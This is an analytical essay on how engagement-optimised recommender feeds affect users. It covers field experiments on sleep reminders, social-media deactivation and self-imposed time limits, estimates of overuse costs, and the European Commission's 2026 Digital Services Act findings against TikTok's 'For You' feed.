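Luo and colleagues argue that neither novelty nor persuasion would predict lasting changes across 38 categories. If the clips had been a novelty, the extra viewing should have been concentrated on them and ended with the campaign. If they had persuaded people that late-night videos were fun, the effect should have faded as people forgot the message. The researchers take more seriously the possibility that the clips advertised celebrity content or the app as a whole. Time spent on live streams, which the short-video ranking doesn't control, did not change, which is evidence against a general increase in people's attachment to the app.

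Habit is harder to rule out. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) found that temporary incentives to use social media less had lasting effects, which suggests that its use is habit-forming. A week of later nights could therefore have led to more late nights even if the recommender had not changed. Luo and colleagues reply that habit would repeat people's old viewing patterns instead of changing the mix of videos. This holds only if staying up later did not itself change the mix.

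Two more groups would have made the experiment much more informative. One could have received ordinary celebrity clips that didn't mention sleep, to separate the effect of the message from the effect of the celebrity. The other could have received the sleep clips while the platform kept all their later activity out of its training data. If late-night use had risen as much and for as long in that group, learning from that activity could not have explained the increase.

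Treated and control users also shared a recommender, so what it learned from one group could have affected the other. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call this symbiosis bias in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*. They studied a test in which a large recommender boosted newly published content in some countries. People in the other countries watched more new content the more their tastes overlapped with those of the treated countries. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the boost also affected the untreated countries through the shared training data.

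In the sleep experiment, a leak of this kind would have increased the control group's viewing too and made the measured effect too small, so Luo and colleagues call their estimates conservative lower bounds. The leak was probably small, because only a tenth of users received the boost and a user's recommendations depend mainly on their own history. But a small trial would miss some of what the system learns once everyone gets the reminder, which would matter to a platform planning a wider launch.

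### Protective measures as training data

If the proposed mechanism is right, the campaign failed because it gave the recommender new information about people without changing its objective. The platform still ranked videos by predicted viewing time, likes and shares, so it used that information to keep people watching. The format probably made this worse. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a reminder to take a break helps if it has little immediate appeal of its own, and a charming clip of a film star has a lot.

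A platform could exclude responses to the reminders from its training data, but this would only partly solve the problem. If someone sees a clip and then stays up for another hour, the recommender still learns from that hour of ordinary viewing. Changing the objective would go further. If the ranking penalised predicted viewing after 1 a.m., better knowledge of a user could help the system to end the session, though the platform would be deliberately giving up late-night engagement. The same issue could arise with the screen-time breaks that the European Commission wants from TikTok, if the recommender continues to optimise for engagement around them.

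*Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) describes a field experiment on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, in which researchers paid some participants to turn off personalisation for four weeks. Afterwards, these people used Douyin less than the control group and said they worked or studied more efficiently. They also had a more negative attitude towards Douyin, so a company would have little reason to encourage users to turn personalisation off. The experiment suggests that restricting the recommender can reduce use where adding a message to its feed may not, although the two experiments involved different people and very different incentives.

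Luo and colleagues also see a commercial use for their result, since platforms could deliberately run similar campaigns to discover tastes that their recommenders have missed. They acknowledge that this conflicts with the reminder's original purpose. A company could publicise a campaign as good for users' health and keep it because it increased viewing.

### Better matching or more overuse

The extra viewing may have come from people who were glad to find videos they liked, or from people who wanted to sleep and couldn't stop. Kleinberg and colleagues' model shows that longer sessions are consistent with either explanation, and so is watching more of what the feed offers. Luo and colleagues leave the effect on welfare open, and they had no data on sleep, which the campaign was supposed to protect. The Foster School of Business describes a study that linked adopting TikTok to more screen time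 and less sleep, but found no measurable effect of heavy Netflix adoption on sleep. Overuse is therefore a real concern here, though that study doesn't show why viewing rose in this experiment.

Data on what people had planned to watch would help. *Just One More Clip* (Bao, 2026) infers such plans from purchases on a US platform for short dramas. The platform's most popular series has 80 one-minute episodes, and viewers pay for most of them with tokens. A $4.99 token package buys about eight episodes, while a $29.99 package buys about 82 at a much lower price per episode. Someone who keeps buying the small package presumably had not planned to watch the whole series. According to the paper's latest abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Short Videos, Big Self-Control Problems* (2026), paying users watched 82.1% more than they had intended.

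Buying a small package can also be sensible for someone who isn't sure they will like the series. Bao therefore calculated how much people would have saved on average if everyone making their first $4.99 purchase at a given stage had bought the $9.99 package instead. The larger package would have saved them money only between episodes 40 and 70, where about a sixth of the purchases were made. Bao considers this strong evidence of self-control problems because the method is designed to underestimate them. The result also suggests that caution explains many of the small purchases.

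Bao used a model to estimate how much profit the company would lose by reducing overuse. A compulsory five-minute break whenever someone buys tokens would cut the average user's loss from $0.25 to $0.07 and the company's profit by 13%. Removing the $4.99 package would turn the user's loss into a gain of $0.21 but cut profit by 25%. These figures could still change, since the estimate of how long a temptation lasts on average has risen from 6.6 minutes in *Just One More Clip* (Bao, 2025) to 11.2 minutes in the latest abstract.

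A platform with a free feed can't infer people's plans from purchases, but it could ask a random sample of users at midnight what time they planned to stop. If a reminder made people stay longer past their planned time, the extra viewing would look like overuse. If they instead planned to stop later and did so, the extra viewing would more likely be the result of better matching.

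## Experiments that pay people to leave or limit social media

Economists have paid people to give up a free app or use it less, to find out how much the app is worth to them and how much of their use they regret. The economists recorded how much money people wanted, what limits they set for themselves and how they felt afterwards. On average, people felt slightly better after leaving, although they wanted to be paid to leave.

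### Prices, limits and moods

Economists usually measure a free product's value by willingness to accept, the smallest payment for which someone would give it up for a set time. If a person would accept $40 but not $39 to leave Instagram for a month, the month is worth $40 to them by this measure. The sum of these amounts over all users is the consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it.

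People might overstate their price for giving up an app in the hope of a better offer, so experimenters make the choice real. A participant goes down a list of amounts and chooses between the money and the app at each one. A computer then picks one of the amounts at random, and the experimenter carries out the participant's choice. Suppose someone's true price is $40 but they hold out for $60. If the computer picks $70, they get the same $70 they would have got by answering honestly. If it picks $50, they keep the app, though taking the money would have left them $10 better off.

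The price someone sets for giving up social media for a month reflects more thought than a click, but it may still include the discomfort of breaking a habit. Economists therefore also study whether people want limits on their own future use. Someone who can stop whenever they like has no reason to pay for a lock on their phone, so paying for one suggests the kind of inner conflict that Kleinberg and colleagues modelled.

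With mood surveys, researchers ask people how they feel instead of inferring their welfare from their choices. They randomly assign some people to leave an app and ask everyone the same questions before and after. The results depend on honest and consistent answers, and the surveys miss benefits that don't affect mood, such as knowing what is in the news.

### Leaving Facebook and Instagram

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which Facebook users deactivated their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm election. They spent less time online and more time watching television alone and socialising with family and friends. They also knew less about the news and became less politically polarised. Their well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations, according to a June 2026 policy brief by Allcott and colleagues.

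After the experiment, these people used Facebook much less than before and valued it less. Part of the original price may therefore have reflected habit or a mistaken idea of life without Facebook. The researchers conclude that the usual measures may overstate consumer surplus.

Academics and Meta ran a much larger experiment together before the 2020 presidential election, and the academics had the final say over the analysis. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay away for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay away for one week, so the comparison measures the effect of five extra weeks away. Because everyone had agreed to deactivate, the two groups were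 less likely to answer differently just because they knew they were in a study.

Participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed and anxious over the past four weeks. An index of the three answers improved by 0.060 SD for people who left Facebook and 0.041 SD for people who left Instagram. The published precision implies 95% intervals of about 0.03 to 0.09 for Facebook and 0.01 to 0.07 for Instagram. After adjustment for the study's many other outcomes, the Instagram result is no longer statistically significant.

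These effects are small. On the survey's five-point scale, the average change is equivalent to about four people in a hundred feeling happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness improve well-being by 0.27 SD on average, so leaving Facebook had about 22% of that effect and leaving Instagram about 15%. (The paper swaps these two percentages.) Seven earlier experiments had found an average improvement of 0.11 SD, but they were far smaller and less precise.

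Participants who left one app also spent most of the time they saved on other apps. Among those who let the researchers track their phones, deactivating Facebook cut its use by 37 minutes a day but total app use by only 9. Deactivating Instagram cut its use by 20 minutes a day but didn't reduce total app use. The Instagram result therefore measures the effect of replacing Instagram with a mix of TikTok, YouTube, web browsing and other apps. If all feeds lowered people's mood equally, replacing one with another would have no effect, so the experiment can't show whether feeds in general are harmful.

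Women aged 18 to 24 gained the most from leaving Instagram, at 0.111 SD, and the estimates for every other group were less than half as large. On Facebook, people over 35 gained more than younger users. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, so the results are better treated as hypotheses to test. Politically active participants did not gain significantly more than others, which does not support the idea that leaving helped mainly by sparing people election news.

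The participants were also unusual. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the study, and everyone who took part had agreed to leave for $25 a week. That requirement excluded the people who valued the platforms most, who might have felt worse without them.

### Separating habit from self-control

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott and colleagues separate two forces that can increase use. One is habit formation, where using an app today makes it more appealing tomorrow. The other is a lack of self-control, where people use the app more in the moment than they would have chosen in advance. Habits can be harmless, as when someone enjoys a forum more after getting to know its regulars, but they also prolong the effects of a lapse in self-control.

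The experiment ran in spring and summer 2020 with about 2,000 American adults, who installed an Android app that recorded their screen time. The experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. To measure habit, the researchers offered a random quarter of participants about $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. It was still 19 minutes a day below the control group's in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes below in the next three weeks.

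To measure self-control problems, researchers gave a random 60% of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. New limits took effect the next day, and most people could not override them immediately. The researchers offered no reward for setting limits, but 78% of this group set limits that actually restricted them and kept doing so until the final weeks. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

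Participants also compared the bonus for reducing use with a fixed payment. Someone with perfect self-control should prefer a fixed payment equal to what they expect to earn from the bonus, because they wouldn't have to give anything up to get it. But 24% valued the bonus more because they wanted the incentive to use their phones less.

To estimate how much use self-control problems cause in the long run, the researchers built a model in which people judge use differently in advance and in the moment:

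value in advance = u(x, s)

value in the moment = u(x, s) + γx

Here x is use, γ is the strength of temptation and s is a stock of habit, which makes further use more appealing. After each three-week period the stock becomes ρ(s + x), where ρ is less than 1, so the effect of past use fades. The researchers estimated these quantities from the experiment, then set γ to zero and calculated the level at which use would settle.

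A rough calculation shows why the result is larger than the 22-minute effect of the limits. For each minute the bonus group cut from its use, it used 0.34 minutes less in the next period (19 ÷ 56) and 0.21 minutes less in the one after. If these later reductions keep shrinking at the same rate, they eventually add up to about 0.92 minutes, so a permanent cut of 22 minutes would grow to about 42. The full model gives 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use.

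Individual participants differ widely from this average. According to the 2026 brief, self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants but more than 100 minutes for 13%.

The 31% estimate could be too low, because the model assumes that the limits removed self-control problems completely. Adjusting the sample to resemble the US population also raises the estimate. But the surveys guided participants through setting limits that matched their stated ideal, and some may have done so to please the researchers, which would make the estimate too high. The estimate also includes web browsing, and even within the social apps it doesn't separate the effect of ranking from any effects of notifications, boredom or messages from friends.

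The experiment gives some support to Kleinberg and colleagues' assumption that users foresee their own lapses. The control group underestimated its future use by only about 6 minutes a day, or 4%. However, the survey had just reminded people of their recent use, so they could predict well by repeating that number. The researchers announced the bonus three weeks in advance, and participants correctly predicted that its effects would last. Yet they barely cut down beforehand, although weakening the habit early would have made the later reduction easier. Their early reduction was only 12% of what the model predicts for people who fully account for habit.

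Both treatments brought people's screen time closer to what they considered ideal, and participants reported losing less sleep to their phones and using them less mindlessly. The effects on general well-being were again small:

| Treatment | Length | Change in well-being, SD |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving Facebook, 2018 | 4 weeks | +0.09 |
| Leaving Facebook, 2020 | 5 extra weeks | +0.060 |
| Leaving Instagram, 2020 | 5 extra weeks | +0.041 |
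| Payment for using six kinds of app less, 2020 | 3 weeks | +0.09 |
| Optional time limits, 2020 | up to 6 weeks | +0.04 (not significant) |

The indices contain different questions, so small differences between the rows mean little. In the *Digital Addiction* experiment, most of the gain came from better concentration and less distraction. Happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression did not change significantly.

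### The cost of overuse

In the 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost the average user $4.62 in welfare over three weeks, or about $20.3 billion a year across 254 million American users. Overuse of 48 minutes a day adds up to about 17 hours over those three weeks, so the loss is roughly 27 cents per hour. The loss per hour is low because, in their model, the first extra minute is worth almost as much as whatever else the person could have been doing, and only the last minutes are clearly a bad use of time. Kleinberg and colleagues' model assigns no value to the extra use, so it would imply a much larger loss.

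The brief also cites estimates that individual platforms generate from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year in consumer surplus in the United States. These estimates don't rule out substantial overuse, since people can use a platform too much and still be glad to have it.

If these estimates are right, eliminating overuse would reduce use of the platforms by almost a third and make the average user about $80 a year better off. Users would gain more than the companies lost if an hour of overuse brings in less than 27 cents of profit. The data are from 2020, before short-video feeds became so widespread, and Allcott and colleagues say that such features may have changed the amount of addictive use.

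### When everyone would rather quit

All these prices come from people deciding whether to leave while everybody else stays. A person may demand money to quit alone and still prefer that everyone quit. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), Bursztyn and colleagues questioned whether such prices measure welfare. According to Allcott and colleagues' summary, users put a positive value on social media when considering only their own use, but welfare turns negative after counting the effects on non-users.

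Suppose there are 100 students at a college, and each values a month like this (the numbers are invented):

| Situation | Value to the student |
|---|---|
| Everyone uses the app | −$10 |
| The student quits and everyone else stays | −$50 |
| Nobody uses the app | $0 |

Quitting alone makes a student $40 worse off, so each student will demand at least $40 to do it. Adding up these prices gives an estimated consumer surplus of $4,000 a month. But the students would be $1,000 better off in total if the app didn't exist, and each would pay up to $10 for everyone to quit. The estimate is misleading because each price measures the benefit of using the app over being left out, and nobody would be left out if the app didn't exist.

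The students may also be unable to leave the app a few at a time. Suppose using the app is always worth −$10, and the loss from being left out falls in proportion to the number of other students who have quit. A student is then better off quitting only once more than 80% of the others have quit. Until then, engagement and retention would look excellent, even though every student would prefer that the app didn't exist.

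The brief describes how some American parents have tried to solve a similar problem with smartphones. In a pledge called "Wait Until 8th", they promise not to give their children smartphones before the end of eighth grade. The pledge takes effect only when at least ten families from the same grade and school have signed, so no child has to be the only one without a phone.

People who would prefer that everyone quit are judging a world they have not experienced. They may imagine spending the time with friends, but participants who left Instagram in 2020 spent the freed time on other apps. If one popular app replaced another, the students would gain little. Self-control problems could also make the trap worse. According to the brief, one person's overuse may draw in others, whose own habits then strengthen. The 31% estimate leaves out this effect.

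### Consumer surplus from personalised rankings

A large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, described by Uğurel and Yabe, provides more favourable evidence about recommenders. Personalised rankings brought substantial gains in estimated consumer surplus compared with showing everyone the same list ordered by sales, although some people gained much more than others.

To estimate consumer surplus from people's choices, economists have to assume that people generally choose what is good for them. A shopper who picks a $300 sofa from a personalised list over the bestseller at the same price presumably likes it better, and the ranking has helped them find it. The assumption is fairly reasonable for purchases like this, because people spend their own money and usually have time to think.

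The assumption that people make considered choices is much less reasonable for a feed that plays the next video automatically than for shopping. An estimate that relied on it would count even regretted viewing as a gain. Shoppers also act on impulse, so the surplus from personalised shopping could include some purchases that people later regretted.

The baseline also limits what the result implies for feeds. A list of bestsellers ignores individual tastes, so the experiment shows that some personalisation is better than none. It didn't compare a ranking that maximises engagement with a personalised one that avoids exploiting impulses. Personalisation could easily create a large surplus overall even if its most aggressive forms reduced it.

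### Leaving an app and changing its ranking

Leaving Facebook removes the ranking, but also the friends, advertisements, notifications and groups. The effects of deactivation therefore can't be attributed to the recommender.

A better ranking could improve well-being by more than deactivation does, because deactivation also takes away things people value. Suppose a feed's ranking lowers well-being by 0.15 SD while contact with friends through the app raises it by 0.09 SD. Leaving would improve well-being by 0.06 SD, but switching to a ranking that did no harm would improve it by 0.15 SD. Experiments with reordered feeds have found no improvement in general well-being, though the changes they tested were fairly mild.

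Evidence from Facebook's early years suggests that ranking isn't the only source of harm. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin studied Facebook's arrival at American colleges in 2004 and 2005 and found that students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations. Allcott and colleagues point out that Facebook had no news feed then, so a ranked feed can't have caused this. Facebook's arrival also affected whole colleges at once, whereas the deactivation experiments took individuals off the platform while their friends stayed on it. The two kinds of study could therefore give different answers even for the same app.

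A few weeks may also be too short to show the long-term effects. Participants in *Digital Addiction* were still using the apps less than normal six weeks after the payments ended, so benefits might grow as old habits weaken. They might also fade once the novelty of a break wears off. And because participants knew they had left Facebook, some may have reported feeling better because they thought they were supposed to. Paying the control group to leave for a week reduces this problem, but the researchers acknowledge they can't rule it out.

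The time-limit tool is more useful than deactivation for studying rankings because people can keep the app and show how much of it they want. Allcott and colleagues suggest classing a feature as engaging if people would want to allow themselves more use in future, and as addictive if they would want to restrict it. They say that courts and policymakers need research on this distinction. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in how they designed their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages.

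A platform could apply this idea by randomly assigning users to one of two rankings and helping both groups set limits for the following week. If users of one ranking watched more and also chose looser limits, they would probably be getting more of what they wanted. If they watched more but chose tighter limits, the extra viewing would be much harder to defend.

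## The European Commission's demands on TikTok's feed

A regulator can demand a restraint that no platform would have chosen to test. On 6 November 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, told TikTok to redesign its "For You" feed and suggested that it stop using viewing time to choose videos. The Commission's announcement included no estimate of how much the changes would reduce use of TikTok or benefit its users.

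### How the cases work

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is an EU law on online platforms, with extra duties for the largest ones. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that Article 34 requires these large platforms to assess the risks their services create, including the influence of their recommender systems. Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks. The Commission's case is that TikTok assessed the risks badly and did too little about them, so it doesn't have to show that ranking by engagement is illegal in itself.

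The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok in February 2024 and has pursued several complaints separately. According to The Straits Times' *EU tells TikTok to change ‘harmful’ For You feed*, the Commission also told Meta in July 2026 to change the "addictive design" of Facebook and Instagram.

| Date | Platform | Subject | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | TikTok | Researchers' access to public data | Preliminary findings |
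| December 2025 | TikTok | Transparency of advertising | Settled by binding commitments |
| 6 February 2026 | TikTok | Addictive design | Preliminary findings |
| July 2026 | Facebook and Instagram | Addictive design | Preliminary findings |
| 24 July 2026 | TikTok | Safety of minors' accounts | Preliminary findings |
| 6 November 2026 | TikTok | "For You" feed | Preliminary findings |

Preliminary findings are roughly a statement of charges. The company can inspect the Commission's evidence and reply in writing, and the Commission consults the European Board for Digital Services, a body of national regulators. If the Commission still holds its view, it may issue a non-compliance decision and fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*. A company can also avoid a fine by offering remedies,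 as TikTok did over advertising. By November 2026, the Commission had accused TikTok five times without fining it, according to Mediafax's *Comisia Europeană acuză TikTok că își atrage utilizatorii în „găuri de iepure*.

Changing the feed could eventually cost a company more than the maximum fine, which is 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Suppose a company earns a fifth of its turnover in the EU, and a new ranking there reduces that by 10%. It would lose 2% of its worldwide turnover a year, which would add up to the maximum fine after three years. But paying the fine and keeping the old feed may not be an option, because the DSA also allows periodic penalties for as long as a company fails to comply.

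### Addictive design

The February findings concern infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and TikTok's highly personalised recommender. The European Commission says in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) that constantly rewarding users with new content puts their brains into "autopilot mode", which may lead to compulsive behaviour and weaken self-control. This is close to what Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness.

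The Commission says TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use in its risk assessment, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it. It also says TikTok's screen-time tools are too easy to dismiss and its parental controls require time and skill from parents.

The Commission wants TikTok to disable features such as infinite scroll "over time", introduce effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender. "Over time" could mean phasing out infinite scroll for everyone, or switching it off once a user has scrolled for a while. The second version would probably reduce viewing much less, because it wouldn't affect short sessions.

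The evidence supports the Commission's emphasis on breaks that are hard to ignore. The strict time limits in *Digital Addiction* reduced use, but the celebrity sleep reminders increased late-night viewing. Bao estimates that compulsory breaks would reduce profit by 13%, but that figure comes from a paid drama app, and a free feed supported by advertising could lose more or less.

TikTok called the February findings "categorically false", DW reported, and promised to challenge them "through every means available to us".

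### Rabbit holes

The November findings are about what the recommender selects. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to Commission officials, this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender. A "rabbit hole" is a feed that narrows around one theme as the user engages with it. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* gives sadness, isolation and body image as examples of themes that can do harm when repeated endlessly.

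Report.az's *TikTok's algorithms deemed dangerous to mental health of EU users* (2026) explains that if someone repeatedly watches or likes weight-loss videos, the system treats this as interest and recommends more of them. The Commission says this repetition may increase sadness and anxiety, lower self-esteem and worsen existing eating disorders.

A feed could narrow quickly, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose each theme's share of the next batch of videos equals its share of viewing time in the last one, and a user watches body-image videos 1.5 times as long as others. If these videos start at 5% of the feed, they make up about 29% after five batches and 75% after ten. The user's relative viewing time per video stays constant throughout, so a rabbit hole can form without any change in taste. TikTok's feed mixes in other material, which would slow the process or stop it earlier.

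Investigators deliberately studied videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, from trends such as "what I eat in a day". They obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. Users of the Chinese platform in the sleep-reminder study typically got about 400 videos a day, so 20,000 videos is about 50 days of one person's feed. A sample that size could easily be enough to show that rabbit holes occur, but whether it can show how common they are depends on how the investigators chose the accounts and videos. The Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, which also prevents outsiders from checking the results.

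The Commission needs evidence about people, not just an analysis of videos, to establish that the feed made anyone's mental health worse. Officials told reporters that they concentrated on mental health because the evidence there was strongest, but they have not published a measured effect on TikTok users.

### Why TikTok's safeguards fall short

TikTok acknowledges part of the problem. Isola notes that TikTok's 2025 risk assessment has a section on "Concentrated Content", which the company says may harm well-being even when every video complies with the rules. TikTok's main safeguard is a set of "dispersion" models, which are supposed to prevent runs of similar videos on sensitive themes. The assessment doesn't state how much repetition the models allow.

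According to officials, dispersion doesn't diversify the feed enough, refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. The Commission says the tap stops working because the algorithm gives viewing time priority over the user's request. In the example above, if a tap halved the ratio of body-image videos to other videos, continued lingering would push the ratio above its old level within two batches (0.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 1.125).

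TikTok told Reuters that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and misrepresented the platform's architecture and its commitment to safety, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. It said it gives users "direct and intuitive control over their content experience". TikTok's data on what people see in the days after they tap "not interested" could settle the dispute over control.

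### Dropping viewing time

A short-video app plays the next video automatically, and most viewers neither like nor share most of what they see. Viewing time is therefore the only signal that every video produces. Each invented score below is 0.05 points per expected second of viewing, plus the probability of a like, minus five times the probability of a "not interested" tap.

| Video | Expected viewing | P(like) | P("not interested") | Score with viewing time | Score without it |
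|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-loss diary | 40 seconds | 0.03 | 0.04 | 1.83 | −0.17 |
| Guitar lesson | 25 seconds | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1.30 | 0.05 |
| Short joke | 10 seconds | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Removing viewing time from the ranking moves the weight-loss diary from first place to last, as the Commission would hope. But it also puts the joke above the guitar lesson, because people who watch a lesson to the end don't always think to like it. The ranking loses information about what people value as well as about what they can't stop watching.

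A feed ranked without viewing time could also reward videos whose creators beg for likes, much as YouTube's ranking rewarded misleading thumbnails before it took account of watch time in 2012. But Narayanan's objection to ranking by dwell time applies fairly well to the weight-loss diary.

The most similar experiments are consistent with a wide range of effects on use. Chronological feeds reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, but they used no engagement signals and mostly showed posts from accounts people had chosen to follow. TikTok might lose less use because it would keep likes, shares and comments, or it might lose more because it depends less on followed accounts. Turning off personalisation on Douyin also reduced use, but that change was much broader than removing one signal.

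The size of the loss also depends on what "disable viewing time as an indicator" covers. TikTok could remove predicted viewing time from the score but still use people's viewing histories to predict their likes. It could also stop using viewing time in the model altogether but keep launching whichever version keeps people on the app longest. Repeated testing could then gradually bring back much of what the Commission wanted to remove.

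The change also wouldn't stop every rabbit hole. The Commission's example includes a user who both watches and likes weight-loss videos. If a feed followed likes instead of viewing time, and the user liked body-image videos 1.5 times as often as other videos, the feed would narrow at the same rate.

### Explicit preferences and controls

The Commission also wants TikTok to rely more on users' explicit preferences, and to make its controls easier to find and use. This would mean a larger and longer-lasting penalty for "not interested" in the ranking formula. An official quoted by Mediafax said the button must have a real and lasting effect. The official also counted likes among the implicit signals that should get less weight. That is debatable, since a like is a deliberate act, and viewing time is the only signal the Commission proposes disabling in its published examples.

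Explicit signals are scarce. An official said only 0.2% of TikTok users choose the non-personalised feed that the DSA entitles them to. This may be because people like the personalised feed or because few know about the setting. Evidence from hidden like counts on Meta's platforms suggests that defaults matter a great deal. TikTok would probably have to survey some users and predict everyone else's answers, as several platforms already do.

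Whether this would reduce harm depends on what users ask for. Milli and colleagues' stated-preference feed contained less anger and hostility than the engagement-ranked one, but its political posts attacked the user's political opponents about as often, because people often wanted to see such attacks. Someone with an eating disorder may likewise sincerely ask for more diet videos. Greater control would help people who want to leave a rabbit hole, but those who don't would need a limit on repetition that applies whatever they ask for.

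Better controls could reduce viewing in the short run and still help retention, if users who now give up on a bad feed could fix it instead. TikTok could test this by increasing the button's effect on the feed for a random group of users and following them for several months.

### What the demands target

The February findings are mainly about compulsive use, and the November ones are about legal content that becomes harmful through repetition. Neither announcement accuses TikTok of changing what people like. A feed that gave users a taste for cheerful cookery videos would not seem to fall under either set of findings, though it could be manipulation if users would object to the change. If a rabbit hole changes someone's taste, relying on explicit preferences offers little protection, because they may sincerely ask for more.

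The proposed remedies are broader than the evidence the Commission has described. Its investigators studied sensitive themes, but removing viewing time would also affect videos about football and woodworking. An official said the case was "addressing a business model" built on engagement, which suggests the breadth is deliberate.

A narrower remedy would be to ignore viewing time only for sensitive videos, much as Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts. If such videos made up 3% of viewing, even removing all of them would directly reduce viewing by at most 3%, and by less if people watched something else instead. But a classifier would have to recognise these videos, and it might also demote ones that help people recover from an eating disorder. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues found that hiding toxic posts worsened symptoms of anxiety and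 depression, so reducing exposure to upsetting material may not always help.

New laws may extend the demands to other platforms. Martin reports that the proposed KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026, would ban platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Most large platforms might claim they already comply, because their rankings also use quality scores or negative feedback. The planned Digital Fairness Act may give consumers effective ways to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll.

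### Two American cases

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages to a young woman known in court as K.G.M. TikTok had settled an addiction lawsuit in January, before their trial began, according to Foo (2026). The jury had to decide whether the companies had been negligent and had harmed one person. It did not compare alternative rankings or measure how much engagement a safer design would have lost, and the award is not an estimate of the harm to an average user.

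TikTok settled with the state of Alabama in September 2026. Commission officials said the settlement "does not go as deep" into the recommendation system as their own case. Like the verdict, the settlement did not measure a trade-off between engagement and welfare.

### Measuring compliance

Finally, the Commission demands that TikTok regularly test its algorithm, and the choice of test will largely determine what the other demands achieve. Isola argues that a measure against rabbit holes is effective if it reduces how often, and for how long, users get recommendations that are harmful because they are repetitive. TikTok's assessment instead cites removals of videos that break its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Those figures don't show whether dispersion works, because dispersion deals with videos that TikTok allows. The assessment also reports how many people use TikTok's control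 tools, but usage doesn't show whether the tools work.

Averages would be misleading here too. An average of about 2% could mean that body-image videos make up 2% of everyone's feed, or that they make up half the feed for 3% of users and 0.5% for the rest. Some users are in a rabbit hole only in the second case. TikTok would have to report the length of the longest runs and the number of users above some level of exposure. It would also have to show how many similar videos people get one day, one week and one month after tapping "not interested".

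Reduced exposure may not improve users' welfare, so researchers would also have to survey users. A survey of all users could easily miss a benefit confined to the few most exposed to sensitive themes, so those users would need a separate survey. Researchers would have to identify them before the change, because the new ranking would affect who was exposed afterwards.

For the February case, TikTok could report late-night use and how often people open the app, the indicators the Commission says it disregarded. Neither indicator shows whether someone works late shifts or can't stop watching. Asking a sample of users when they had planned to stop would help tell the two apart.

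Some of the necessary data may already exist. Martin describes a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review. According to the report, the company withheld protections against repeated exposure from a control group of about 10% of its users. The group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Comparing such a group with other users could show how the protections affect exposure, viewing time and retention, but it is hard to justify leaving vulnerable people without a safeguard in order to measure its effects. Introducing a safeguard to users in random order over a few weeks would still allow a comparison, though it would miss slow changes in retention.

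Article 35 of the DSA requires mitigation measures to be proportionate. If TikTok argues that dropping viewing time would disproportionately damage its business, it will presumably need to give the Commission figures for the loss. The Commission could then compare those figures with the benefit to users, if TikTok has measured it.
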